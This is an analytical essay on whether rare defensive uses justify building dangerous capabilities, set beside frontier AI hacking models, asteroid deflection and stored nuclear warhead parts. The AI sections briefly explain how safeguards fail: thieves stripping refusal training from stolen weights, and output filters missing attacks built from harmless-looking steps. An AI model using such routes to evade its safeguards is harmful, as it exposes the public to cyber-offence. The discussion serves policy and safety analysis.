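# When rare defensive uses justify building dangerous AI capabilities

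## The argument for building a dangerous capability for defence

Governments and companies sometimes build a technology that could do great harm, or decline to destroy an existing one, arguing that defenders will need it. People have long made this argument about nuclear weapons, and it has become common in artificial intelligence (AI). It can take very different forms.

In April 2014 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported on the slow dismantling of retired nuclear weapons. The agency in charge had declared some uranium-bearing components of one type of warhead excess, and until March 2013 it planned to start taking them apart in fiscal year 2015. It then held them back "in an indeterminate state" while senior officials evaluated whether they could be used against an asteroid heading for Earth.

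The other case is Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that Anthropic described in *Project Glasswing*, its announcement of 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model surpasses all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public but gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them.

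Although the warhead parts may never leave storage and the model was in use from its first day, the reason for having either is much the same. Each is dangerous, and somebody may need it for protection.

### Terms

A dangerous capability is an ability of a device or AI system that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused, stole or mishandled it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine for AI, including cyber-offence, persuasion, help with acquiring weapons, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. The paper is concerned with extreme harm, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's abilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming someone misused it or it acted against its developers' intentions.

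That rule leaves out how likely misuse is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as one factor in risk, along with the number, means and willingness of malicious actors and how well society has prepared. So someone can agree that a capability is dangerous and still think it poses little risk.

Defensive use means using a capability to prevent or limit harm from a threat, whether natural or hostile. The term describes what someone does with a capability, so an offensive skill can have a defensive use. For example, a bank defends itself when it hires people to break into its own systems to find their weaknesses.

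"Dual-use" has two meanings, as *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes. US regulations have applied it to items with both commercial and military applications, while some writers apply it to anything with both beneficial and harmful purposes. Here it has the broader meaning, so a dual-use capability serves protective and harmful purposes by much the same means. A tool that an army uses both to protect its networks and to attack other networks is dual-use in this sense even if it has no commercial use.

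The treaties against biological and chemical weapons regulate dual-use substances by their purpose rather than by a closed list. The chemical treaty permits their use in research, medicine and protection. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, because each user brings a new purpose to it.

### Four decisions

People who argue about a dangerous capability often talk about "having" it, which can mean building it, keeping it, giving others access to it, or using it. These are separate decisions, and a reason for one is not necessarily a reason for another.

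The warhead components show that the case for keeping a capability can be separate from the case for building or using it. Nobody had built them with asteroids in mind or decided to use them on one. The case for keeping them rested partly on the difficulty of replacing them. The United States no longer produces highly enriched uranium, and the GAO found that the national weapons laboratories had called the component an "irreplaceable national asset". That difficulty is a reason not to dismantle an old device, but it does not support making a new one.

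AI developers can end up with a dangerous capability without deciding to build it. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers might train models with dangerous capabilities "without actively seeking" them, and Anthropic attributes the hacking skill of Mythos Preview to its general strength in coding and reasoning. On that account, the company did not need to set out to build a hacking tool to get one. In such cases, the defensive argument mainly concerns what to do with the capability once it exists. Other models are trained for a dangerous capability deliberately. *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that the company trained that model specifically to find and validate exploitable flaws.

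Developers can grant different levels of access to a dangerous capability. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI first offered GPT‑6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse. Anthropic has run three tiers of access for security professionals since October 2026. Having access does not authorise every use, since an approved customer may have permission to test one company's network but not another's.

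### Why a model is harder to contain than a bomb

All of these AI systems are, or are built on, frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) included danger in an early definition of the term, describing frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. As newer models become more capable, an older model can therefore fall behind the frontier within a year or so while remaining just as able to do harm.

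Physically, a developer holds mainly a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Producing the weights of a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), but copying them is inexpensive. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting weights while a model is running, notes that someone who has taken a model can reuse it, adapt it or offer it to others "at negligible marginal cost". Because the theft leaves the original in place, an inventory check that would reveal a missing warhead would not reveal a stolen model.

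A model's safeguards may not survive the theft either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training is stored in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove it and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

Rivals can also rebuild a model without stealing anything. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a model behind access controls can leak, or others can replicate or independently reimplement it. Building a model takes chips, data and expertise, which are expensive but far more widespread than the scarce material needed for a bomb.

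Building a dangerous model is riskier if it is easy to steal, but refusing to build it may do little to keep the capability from attackers who could easily build their own.

### The five premises

For a defensive use to justify building a dangerous capability, five things must hold:

1. Need: a serious threat exists that the capability would meet.
2. No safer substitute: no less dangerous means would do as well.
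3. Timing: the capability must exist before the threat appears.
4. Net harm: misuse, theft, accidents and rivals' reactions would cost less than the harm prevented.
5. Authority: whoever decides on the capability and holds it has the right to do so and can be relied on.

If one of them fails, so does the case for building, but there may still be a case for a lesser step, such as keeping an existing device locked up.

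Zhuo and colleagues give an unusually full version of this argument as it applies to AI. They argue on economic grounds that the capability is needed. An attack pays when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful attack brings in $10,000. If each attempt takes $1,000 of skilled labour, the attacker must succeed more than one time in ten to profit. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision) makes the attempt for $1, one success in ten thousand covers the cost. Attackers could then go after the many small or neglected systems that have never been worth an expert's time, even with agents that were not especially good.

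Zhuo and colleagues argue that a tool's unreliability need not deter criminals, because early phishing kits were unreliable and still made money. They also argue that it would be risky to plan on AI progress stalling. Events soon supported this view. In February 2026 they described training agents to discover zero-days, flaws still unknown to a program's own developers, as "underexplored", and two months later Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of them.

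The paper's argument about substitutes has a gap. It reviews the usual ways of preventing misuse and finds each inadequate. Filtering hacking material out of the training data leaves a model's general reasoning intact, and an attacker can remove its refusals with a little further training. Output filters can miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. These weaknesses support the claim that attackers will get the capability, but they don't show that defenders need it too. Defenders might do enough with tools that find and repair flaws without exploiting them. The paper responds that such tools struggle to predict how attacks will unfold, but it expressly leaves aside the use of AI to strengthen traditional software security, which is where a safer substitute would most likely come from.

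Their own plan includes a partial substitute for the hacking agent. They would confine the agent to an isolated replica of real systems, record what it does there, and use the records to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws. They would release only these defensive agents to the public. If this works, it weakens the case for giving many people access to the hacking agent, but not the case for building it.

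Defenders can wait to build a defence if the warning time is longer than the time it takes to build it. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued against developing asteroid deflection early, largely because they expected decades of warning. In computer security there may be no warning, because nobody can prepare for an attack through a particular flaw that they do not know exists. Developers therefore present the matter as a race. The title of OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, from August 2026, states this premise, and Anthropic wrote that "it will not be long" before such capabilities spread. Both companies sell these models, so there is reason to look for other evidence, though that doesn't mean they are wrong.

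Some notation helps with net harm. Let *p* be the probability that the threat arrives over some period, *H* the harm it would do, and *r* the share of that harm which the capability would prevent beyond what the best safer substitute would prevent. Let *M* be the expected harm that the capability itself brings about over the same period. Building it reduces harm overall only if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *M*.

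A terrible threat is not enough by itself to justify building the capability. If a safer tool would do nearly as well, *r* is close to zero, which shrinks the left side. *M* also includes more than deliberate misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offence, since a tool that detects vulnerabilities can help an attacker find them, and it treats the net effect as an open question. Further harm could come from rivals who see the capability and hurry to match it.

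The hardest part of estimating *M* is deciding what would have happened otherwise. Suppose attackers will build an equally good model within six months regardless. A theft today then exposes the world to the danger six months early, which could be very bad but is limited. If they would have needed ten years, or would never have tried, the same theft does far more harm. People who agree on every technical fact about a model can therefore disagree about net harm because they disagree about how fast others will catch up. A developer who insists that attackers will soon have the capability anyway is implying that the theft of its own model would be less serious, but also that its lead is worth less.

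Authority over a dangerous capability involves both the right to decide how it is used and the reliability to guard it. An elected government may have that right but be careless, and a company may guard a capability well without having been given the right to decide. Zhuo and colleagues deal mostly with reliability. They argue that teaching AI agents to hack is defensible only if someone can ensure that the skill serves defence, and they concede that keeping it in the hands of responsible researchers may be harder than creating it. They say much less about who should be entitled to choose those researchers. Anthropic picked the recipients of Mythos Preview itself, while suggesting that an independent body might be the ideal home for such projects in the medium term. Shevlane and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor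 or regulator before going ahead.

### Two senses of "rare"

Defenders of a dangerous capability often concede that they would rarely use it. This can mean two things, and the premises apply differently to each.

Some defensive uses are rare because the threat hardly ever arises. Asteroid deflection is the clearest example. Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact at one in a few thousand per century. A device built to deflect asteroids would spend almost its entire life in storage, and its owners would risk theft or accident every year for a benefit they would most likely not live to see.

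A use is rare in degree when the threat is daily but defenders only occasionally need the most dangerous form of the skill to meet it. Much of a security team's work is reading code, deciding which reported flaws are urgent, studying malicious programs and checking that repairs hold. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company's general model can handle the "vast majority" of such work when its restrictions are loosened somewhat for approved defenders. A more permissive version, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, is for cases where the team must go beyond analysis and prove in a controlled setting that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

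Cyberattacks are constant, so most cyber defence is not a rare use. Anthropic roughly estimates that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year worldwide. But defenders may only rarely need a working exploit, meaning a program or method that uses a flaw to get into a system or do damage. For a model that can write exploits, *r* in the inequality above should therefore count only the harm that a team with the safer general model would have failed to prevent.

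That amount could be small or large, and the share of tasks is a poor guide to it. Suppose a team has a list of a thousand possible flaws and time to fix fifty. Proving that three of them would let an attacker in might take very little of the team's week and still determine what it repairs first.

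## Sagan and Ostro's case against building asteroid deflection early

In the summer of 1994, the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 was about to hit Jupiter, and scientists were considering how to protect Earth from something similar. The most widely discussed plan was to push a threatening asteroid off course with nuclear explosions. Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, and Ostro, a research scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, agreed that the threat was real. But they argued that building the defence before anyone had found an asteroid heading for Earth would make a catastrophic impact more likely.

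Sagan and Ostro worried mainly about the deflection dilemma, which is that a means of pushing asteroids away from Earth might also be used to push them towards it. They also made an argument about timing that would hold even if nobody ever misused the technology. Critics have mostly attacked the argument about misuse.

### The planetoid bomb

Dandridge Cole, an American aerospace engineer and futurist, and Donald Cox proposed using asteroids as weapons in their 1964 book *Islands in Space*. The National Space Society's tribute to Cole, also titled *Islands in Space*, presents the book as a founding work on exploring, mining and colonising asteroids. In Open Forum's *Planet wars* (2022), the political scientist Daniel Deudney quotes the book's plan for a "planetoid bomb", an asteroid between 2 and 8 kilometres across that would be captured and held ready to drop on an enemy. Its impact would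 release as much energy as several million megatons of TNT.

Cole and Cox thought this would be an ideal deterrent. Bringing the asteroid down would take at least several hours, so enemies would not have to fear a surprise attack, but nobody could stop it once it was falling. They also suggested that an attacker might escape retaliation, because the victims would struggle to tell the strike from a natural catastrophe.

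Cole and Cox wanted the weapon, but Sagan, who took up the subject in 1992, feared that people who didn't want it would build it anyway as a defence. Morrison writes in *Carl Sagan & Edward Teller* that Sagan illustrated the danger with the story of Camarina, a Greek city in ancient Sicily. Its people drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had also protected the city, and their enemies then destroyed it.

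Edward Teller, a physicist and prominent advocate of nuclear weapons, took the opposite view and wanted to develop and test asteroid defences, including nuclear ones. He and Sagan both supported a survey of dangerous asteroids, as Morrison recalls, but they disagreed about what else to do in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

Sagan and Ostro focused on impacts that would disrupt civilisation worldwide, and set the threshold at an asteroid roughly 1.5 kilometres across. Such an impact would release about 100,000 megatons, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. They estimated that one happens about every 500,000 years, a one in 5,000 chance in any given century. These figures date from 1994, when astronomers had found only about 200 of the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit.

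They then argued that a survey would probably reveal a threatening asteroid decades or even centuries before it struck. A team led by David Morrison of NASA had proposed one called Spaceguard. It would take 30 years and $300 million to find more than 95% of the potentially threatening objects at least a kilometre across, using six telescopes around the world. Sagan and Ostro described Spaceguard as arguably "a reasonable and cost-effective precaution", which contradicts Deudney's claim in The Space Review's *The dawn of the age of DART* (2023) that they urged delay even in surveying.

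If the warning is long enough to build a defence after finding the asteroid, waiting hardly reduces safety. The defence may also be better, since Sagan and Ostro expected a few decades of technical progress to produce cheaper and safer methods. In the inequality introduced earlier, *p* × *r* × *H* > *M*, the safer substitute is to survey now and build later if necessary. If that would stop nearly every impact that a ready-made system would stop, *r* is close to zero, and even a small risk from the system outweighs its benefit.

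Long-period comets are an exception. They approach at high speed from far beyond the outermost planet, and gas and dust hide the solid body inside, so astronomers might have only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard, but they still opposed a standing defence against them. They wrote that a defence that could stop a long-period comet was probably more than the world could afford and would bring new risks that seemed "still more unacceptable". Waiting to build carries a risk here, so their case against building depends on the cost and on the danger of misuse.

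### The case from misuse

Sagan and Ostro conceded that turning an asteroid towards Earth is harder than turning one away, but said it is not harder by orders of magnitude. For example, with Alan Harris of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Greg Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory, they calculated that nuclear explosions totalling only about 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on course to hit Earth in 2070. The largest bomb ever tested released about 50 megatons.

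A survey would make it easier to find asteroids that someone could divert into Earth. Astronomers then knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometre across, and Sagan and Ostro expected only about one of these a century to pass close enough for someone to do this. They estimated that there were about 2,000 in total, which at the same rate would provide a candidate about every five years. The catalogue that makes it safe to wait would therefore also help an attacker, but only one who could move an asteroid.

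Sagan and Ostro did not expect a sensible government to do this. They were worried about a ruler like Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945, or a religious fanatic, or careless technicians. They also expected the necessary rockets, nuclear weapons and tracking skills to spread, so that within a few decades many nations might be able to reach an asteroid unnoticed.

They doubted that international controls could be reliable enough. Governments might not share their tracking data, and it was unclear who would pay to monitor nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away, perhaps hidden behind the asteroid. They did acknowledge that many nations would probably be watching an asteroid as easy to divert as 1991 OA, and that somebody might notice the several explosions an attacker would need. They also considered sharing the technology among many nations, so that each could counter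 the others, or restricting it to the United Nations, but thought both ideas "wildly unrealistic at present".

Governments have since set up an international network to share warnings and an advisory group to plan missions. Johnson (2025) explains in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense* that these bodies only coordinate and advise, and their members take on no binding commitments. This arrangement is useful when all governments want to stop an asteroid, but it does little to restrain a government that wants to misuse an asteroid.

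The last step in the argument is a comparison of probabilities. An impact does much the same harm whether it is natural or deliberate. If we count only the danger of asteroid impacts, *M* is therefore about *q* × *H*, where *q* is the chance per century that having the technology leads to an impact that would not otherwise have happened. *H* then cancels out, and building early reduces harm only if

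*p* × *r* > *q*.

Suppose, generously, that *r* is 1, meaning that the system would stop every impact and waiting would stop none. With *p* at one in 5,000, building still does more harm than good if the chance of misuse is greater than one in 5,000 per century. Even someone who was 99.9% sure that nobody would misuse the technology in the next century would have to oppose building it.

Sagan and Ostro did not calculate *q*. They called the probability of misuse "unknown but probably much higher" than that of a natural impact, and supported this mainly with examples of twentieth-century tyrants. These examples show that some rulers have been willing to kill on an enormous scale, but not that one would use an asteroid to do it.

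### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

The fullest reply is *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. It argues that steering an asteroid into Earth is much harder than steering one away. Any path that misses Earth is good enough for defence, but an attack takes precise tracking and perhaps corrections along the way. A system built for defence may therefore be unable to attack.

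Founders Pledge draws on *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, a 2002 study by the US research institute RAND, which considered whether asteroids could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. RAND ruled out asteroids more than a kilometre across, since few people would believe a threat to cause a mass extinction. Smaller ones, from a few tens to a few hundred metres wide, pass by often. About 3,600 times as many asteroids pass closer than the Moon as hit Earth, because the Moon is about 60 Earth radii away and the area they can pass through grows with the square of the distance. An attacker who could divert any asteroid of this size that passed closer than the Moon would find a suitable one every few weeks or months.

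Aiming the asteroid would be the hard part. RAND calculated that a 1% error in the velocity change could move the impact point by about 1,000 kilometres. To be sure of damaging a particular large target, an attacker would have to control that change to within one part in 10,000.

This objection is strong against using asteroids as military weapons, but weaker against the threat Sagan and Ostro feared most, because someone who wants to end civilisation doesn't need to hit a particular city. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so on RAND's figure an attacker who aimed at the middle of the planet could be wrong by several per cent and still hit it. But this attacker would need a much larger asteroid, and so a much more powerful way to move it.

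Asteroids would also be slow weapons. RAND estimated that at least months would pass between the decision to strike and the impact, during which an opponent could force the attacker to give up. Even an asteroid travelling at 240,000 miles per hour would take 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth, according to Founders Pledge. By the time it arrived, the dispute that prompted the attack might be over. The attacker could use the weapon only once and could hardly hide it. A large asteroid would wreck territory the attacker might have wanted to capture, and could also damage the attacker's own country.

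Founders Pledge adds that defenders could push the asteroid away again, but this assumes that they have already built a means of deflection. If most countries had followed Sagan and Ostro's advice and one had secretly ignored it, the others might have no way to deflect the asteroid. They would also have to notice it early. RAND warned that the larger the asteroid, the less chance even an advanced nation would have of diverting it if defenders discovered it only near the end of its path.

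The most persuasive reply is that anyone able to steer an asteroid has easier ways to kill large numbers of people. RAND mainly considered methods that use no nuclear explosives, because it thought a country with nuclear weapons would probably not need asteroids. It estimated that the infrastructure for steering asteroids would cost at least ten times as much as developing and producing nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project had cost about $20 billion in 1996 prices. Chemical and biological weapons are cheaper still, so RAND expected asteroid weapons to remain "safely in the realm of science fiction".

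Founders Pledge admits that military usefulness is an imperfect guide to what people will build. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military value, and some groups, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have appeared to want destruction on a vast scale. But Founders Pledge argues that even for people who want to kill as many others as possible, a contagious biological weapon would be simpler and much cheaper than an asteroid.

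That comparison is less convincing if somebody else has already paid for the system. Sagan and Ostro worried about a "launch-ready armada" built to protect Earth. A tyrant who came to power in the country that owned it would not have to weigh its cost against that of a biological weapon. RAND also noted that a weapons programme on this scale would be hard to hide except inside a large civil space programme, and planetary defence could provide that cover.

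Founders Pledge considers whether a group could hijack a deflection mission through a cyberattack. It thinks hijackers of a test mission would face the aiming problem, because equipment designed to push an asteroid off one path may be unable to steer it onto another. Hijackers could more easily disable a real mission and let the asteroid arrive, but only if one were already on course for Earth. How much the aiming problem protects against hijacking depends on the system's design, since a system that can only give an asteroid a rough shove is much less useful to a hijacker than one that can guide it precisely.

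### Ord and Deudney on future misuse

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls a self-inflicted asteroid impact extremely unlikely but suggests that it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. According to a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he nevertheless recommends research on deflecting asteroids of a kilometre or more, perhaps restricted to methods too inaccurate to serve as weapons.

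Ord suggests that nuclear explosions might meet this condition, since they could knock an asteroid off course without being precise enough to aim it at a particular country. That would deter a government with a particular enemy, but not someone content to hit Earth anywhere, which is the case Sagan and Ostro had in mind with 1991 OA. The explosives would also be dangerous even if nobody ever sent them into space.

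For asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across, Ord puts the chance of an impact at about one in 6,000 in an average century, but only one in 120,000 in the next hundred years. The second figure is lower because the survey has found most of these asteroids, and none of those found is on course to hit us. If we use the lower figure for *p*, early building would reduce harm only if the chance of misuse were below one in 120,000 per century, even with *r* at 1.

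Arguments that asteroids are clumsy weapons can make misuse look very unlikely, but they cannot establish a probability that small. The misuse premise has therefore lost much of its support, but it has not been refuted. Sagan and Ostro's claim that misuse is probably much more likely than a natural impact depends on somebody choosing an asteroid over easier weapons, and they gave no reason to expect that.

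Deudney agrees with the critics about the present but is more worried about the distant future. In The Space Review, he describes an asteroid attack by one group on Earth against another as an indirect form of suicide, since the climate damage would reach the attackers too. That would change if people settled Mars or the asteroids. Colonists could bombard Earth without ruining their own home, and mining would have given them practice at moving asteroids.

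Founders Pledge accepts that the danger may grow if people begin moving asteroids routinely for commercial reasons, but expects such an advanced society to prefer faster, reusable weapons, such as powerful energy beams. There is little evidence for either forecast. In that future, people would be able to move asteroids anyway, so a decision not to build a defence today would do little to prevent the danger.

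Deudney does not want to abandon deflection, because an impact is certain eventually. In Open Forum he proposes that the leading states form a consortium, staffed by members of their armed forces, with the sole legal authority to deflect asteroids. This is close to the sharing that Sagan and Ostro had thought unrealistic. Deudney concedes that if the consortium broke up, several states would be left with the capability.

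### How much warning there would be

Even if asteroids were useless as weapons, there would be little reason to pay for a defence decades before anyone needed it. The argument for waiting depends instead on whether the warning would come in time, and that depends on the size of the object.

Byers and Boley (2023) estimate in *Planetary Defence* that astronomers have found well over 90% of asteroids at least a kilometre across, but only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre. Sagan and Ostro were writing about the larger class, and the survey they supported is largely complete. An asteroid in the smaller class could devastate a whole region, and Byers and Boley expect one to hit Earth about every 30,000 years.

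Smaller asteroids can arrive with very little warning. In July 2019 astronomers detected one called 2019 OK, between 57 and 130 metres across, a day before it passed within 65,000 kilometres of Earth. It could have killed millions of people if it had hit a large city. The timing premise is therefore much weaker for asteroids that threaten a city or a region. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that NASA plans to launch a space telescope in 2027 to find more of them. Anyone who wants a defence against them ready before then can argue that *p* is higher than for a civilisation-ending impact, but *H* is also far lower.

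Even with decades of warning, a government might not know for most of that time whether an asteroid would hit. Byers and Boley explain that astronomers can often be sure of an impact only weeks or months ahead, although a dedicated observing campaign could add years. Until then, the government would know only the probability of an impact, and further observations eventually rule one out for most suspicious asteroids.

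A government that waited until an impact was certain could easily start too late, because deflection usually needs years to work. It usually involves changing the asteroid's speed very slightly, so that each orbit takes slightly more or less time. Over several years the difference builds up, until the asteroid reaches the point where its path crosses Earth's when Earth is somewhere else. Waiting would be safe only if governments started building while an impact was still just a possibility, preferably at a probability they had agreed on beforehand.

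Anyone developing asteroid deflection now would not be starting from nothing, because in September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 160-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. According to Nautilus, the collision shortened that orbit by about 33 minutes. In 1994 Sagan and Ostro had set such methods aside as too weak or unlikely to be available soon, but thought their warning about misuse applied equally to them.

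Sagan and Ostro expected waiting to bring safer methods, and DART supports this because it used no nuclear explosives. It is less clear that a collision could protect us from the asteroids they feared. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across and made of similar material would have about 800 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same impact would change its speed by about one eight-hundredth as much.

Long-period comets are still the strongest objection to waiting. Byers and Boley recount that in 2020 NASA's NEOWISE space telescope discovered one only four months before people could see it with the naked eye. DART took ten months after launch to reach its target. If that comet had been heading for Earth, it would have been too late to start building a defence.

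## Whether to keep nuclear explosives for use against asteroids

A government that already owns nuclear bombs can keep some of them, or parts of them, rather than build new ones if astronomers find an asteroid heading for Earth. In 2014, for example, the GAO found that the United States had held back warhead components from dismantling for possible use against asteroids.

GAO identified the parts as canned subassemblies. *NNSA Completes Critical B61-13 Bomb Components Ahead of Schedule*, a news release from the US nuclear weapons plant Y-12, explains that the subassembly in a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon contains the second stage, sealed in a thin can of stainless steel or aluminium alloy. The first stage, a smaller nuclear explosive, sets off the second. A stored subassembly is therefore not a working bomb. To use one against an asteroid, the United States would also need a suitable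 first stage, the rest of the warhead and a spacecraft to carry it.

The news site Common Dreams (2014) reprinted the passage from the audit. Asteroid defence was one of several reasons that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave for not dismantling such parts. Senior government officials were to decide what would happen to the parts, and the agency's dismantlement programme was coordinating its own evaluation with help from Y-12 and the nuclear weapons design laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos.

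The audit did not name the warhead. Joseph Durso later requested the letter in which the national laboratories had called its subassembly irreplaceable. The correspondence, published as *Planetary defense canned subassembly retention letter*, shows that the NNSA processed the request in 2019 and then sent some documents. The government does not appear to have announced the senior officials' decision, so the agency may still have the parts in storage or may have dismantled them.

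Whether they are worth keeping depends on which asteroids only a nuclear explosion could stop.

### How a nuclear explosion pushes an asteroid

A nuclear bomb that explodes near an asteroid moves it by radiation, because there is no air to carry a blast wave. Between 70% and 80% of the bomb's energy can emerge as X-rays, according to ScienceAlert, a science news site, and a thin layer of the asteroid's surface absorbs them. The layer heats up so fast that it vaporises and flies off into space, and the asteroid recoils like a rocket expelling exhaust.

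The mass of the escaping vapour multiplied by its speed equals the mass of the asteroid multiplied by its change in speed. An asteroid a kilometre across has a mass of about a billion tonnes. Suppose all the vapour leaves in one direction at 2 kilometres per second. To change the asteroid's speed by 1 centimetre per second, the explosion would have to vaporise about 5,000 tonnes of rock, or one part in 200,000 of the asteroid's mass.

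*The Use of Nuclear Explosives To Disrupt or Divert Asteroids* (Dearborn, Patenaude and Managan, 2007), a Livermore study, puts the best height for the explosion at about 0.6 times the asteroid's radius, or 300 metres for an asteroid a kilometre across. At that height, about 11% of the radiation would hit a perfectly spherical asteroid, spread over about 19% of its surface. A lower explosion would put more energy into a smaller area, which would weaken the push and strain the rock more. With a higher explosion, more of the energy would miss the asteroid.

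Operators could adjust the push at the last moment by changing how far from the asteroid the device explodes. *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (Osburg, Blanc and colleagues, 2020) suggests sending a device powerful enough for the worst case, measuring the asteroid on arrival and only then choosing the distance.

Nobody has tried any of this on a real asteroid. Scimex's *Could we use X-rays to defend the planet?* describes a laboratory experiment in which Nathan Moore of Sandia National Laboratories and colleagues fired X-rays at two targets 12 millimetres wide, one of quartz and one of fused silica. The X-rays vaporised the surface of each target, and the expanding vapour pushed both away at about 70 metres per second. This supports the basic mechanism, but small, uniform targets are a poor guide to how a large asteroid would respond, since it may be a loose pile of rubble. Palmer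 (2025) writes that the method may never be tested in space, because a test would violate a treaty and a failed launch could scatter radioactive material in the atmosphere.

### How hard the push must be

A small change in speed puts the asteroid further off schedule with each orbit. If the orbit is nearly circular and the push is along the direction of travel, the percentage change in the orbital period is three times the percentage change in speed, so the distance grows as

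shift ≈ 3 × speed change × time.

With ten years' warning, the push must change the asteroid's speed by about 0.7 centimetres per second to move its arrival by one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres. With one year's warning, the change must be about 7 centimetres per second.

The rule is only approximate. Dearborn and colleagues simulated giving an asteroid on a very elongated orbit a push of 5 centimetres per second 1,000 days before impact. The rule predicts a shift of 2 Earth radii, but the simulated asteroid passed Earth at 3.3 or 1.5 Earth radii, depending on whether the push sped it up or slowed it down. When they waited another 105 days, until the asteroid was near its closest point to the Sun, the same push produced a miss of 7.3 or 5.5 Earth radii. A push there has much more effect on an elongated orbit, so a short delay can be worthwhile. The rule also becomes unreliable when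 less than about one orbit remains. Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss, so planners would want a shift of more than one Earth radius.

The same arithmetic gives the change in speed that NASA's DART spacecraft caused when it hit Dimorphos in 2022. Before the collision, Dimorphos circled its larger companion every 11 hours and 55 minutes, at about 17.5 centimetres per second. The collision shortened the orbit by 33 minutes, or 4.6%. Dividing that percentage by three gives a change in speed of about 1.5%, or 0.27 centimetres per second.

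The table applies the rule to collisions like DART's and to a nuclear device that Osburg and colleagues describe. For the collisions, the assumption is that each asteroid is made of the same material as Dimorphos and responds in the same way, so the speed change is inversely proportional to the asteroid's mass.

| Push | Width of asteroid | Speed change | Time to shift arrival by one Earth radius |
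|---|---|---|---|
| One collision like DART's | 60 m | 5 cm/s | 1.3 years |
| One collision like DART's | 160 m | 0.27 cm/s | 25 years |
| One collision like DART's | 560 m | 0.006 cm/s | 1,100 years |
| One collision like DART's | 1.5 km | 0.0003 cm/s | 20,000 years |
| One-megaton nuclear device | 560 m | 6.5 to 16.5 cm/s | 5 to 12 months |

Engineers could send heavier spacecraft than DART, or several of them, but for large asteroids the mass required soon becomes impractical. The nuclear device in the last row weighs about 550 kilograms. Osburg and colleagues cite a calculation that changing a similar asteroid's velocity by 6.7 centimetres per second through collision would take spacecraft with a total mass of 605,900 kilograms, about 1,100 times as much. *Internet of Spacecraft for Multi-planetary Defense and Prosperity* (2022) estimates more generally that nuclear explosions near an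 asteroid are 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives.

A collision is therefore enough for a small asteroid with a few years' warning, or for one somewhat larger than Dimorphos with several decades' warning. Chinese researchers have estimated a similar limit. *The nuclear option*, a 2024 news article by Chen, reported that scientists in China's deep space programme consider nuclear weapons the best option overall. According to a repost of the article, they estimated that collisions could divert only asteroids less than 140 metres across, or up to 350 metres with 50 years' warning. Bennu, at about 500 metres across, is beyond that limit. Newswise reports that Livermore researchers found a collision would not deflect an asteroid of Bennu's class, while a nuclear explosion would.

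The other well-developed method is the gravity tractor, a spacecraft that hovers beside the asteroid and pulls it gently with its own gravity. Osburg and colleagues think it would need at least a couple of decades of warning.

### When there is too little time to deflect

If the warning is very short, even a nuclear explosion cannot push a large asteroid far enough without breaking it. A rubble pile is held together mainly by gravity. Anything moving faster than about 50 centimetres per second would escape from the kilometre-wide asteroid that Dearborn and colleagues modelled, and the limit is about a tenth as high for an asteroid a tenth as wide. The push needed to deflect a small asteroid in the last year before impact could therefore scatter it.

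Defenders might then break up the asteroid deliberately. Researchers call this method disruption, and Padilla (2021) describes it as putting so much energy into the asteroid that it becomes many widely dispersed fragments. Dearborn and colleagues simulated a 0.9-megaton explosion just below the surface of their kilometre-wide asteroid about three years before impact. On one orbit, the debris spread so widely that Earth would meet only about one part in 100,000 of it. The intact asteroid would have struck with 112,000 megatons of energy. At that fraction, the debris reaching Earth would carry about 1 megaton, divided among many fragments.

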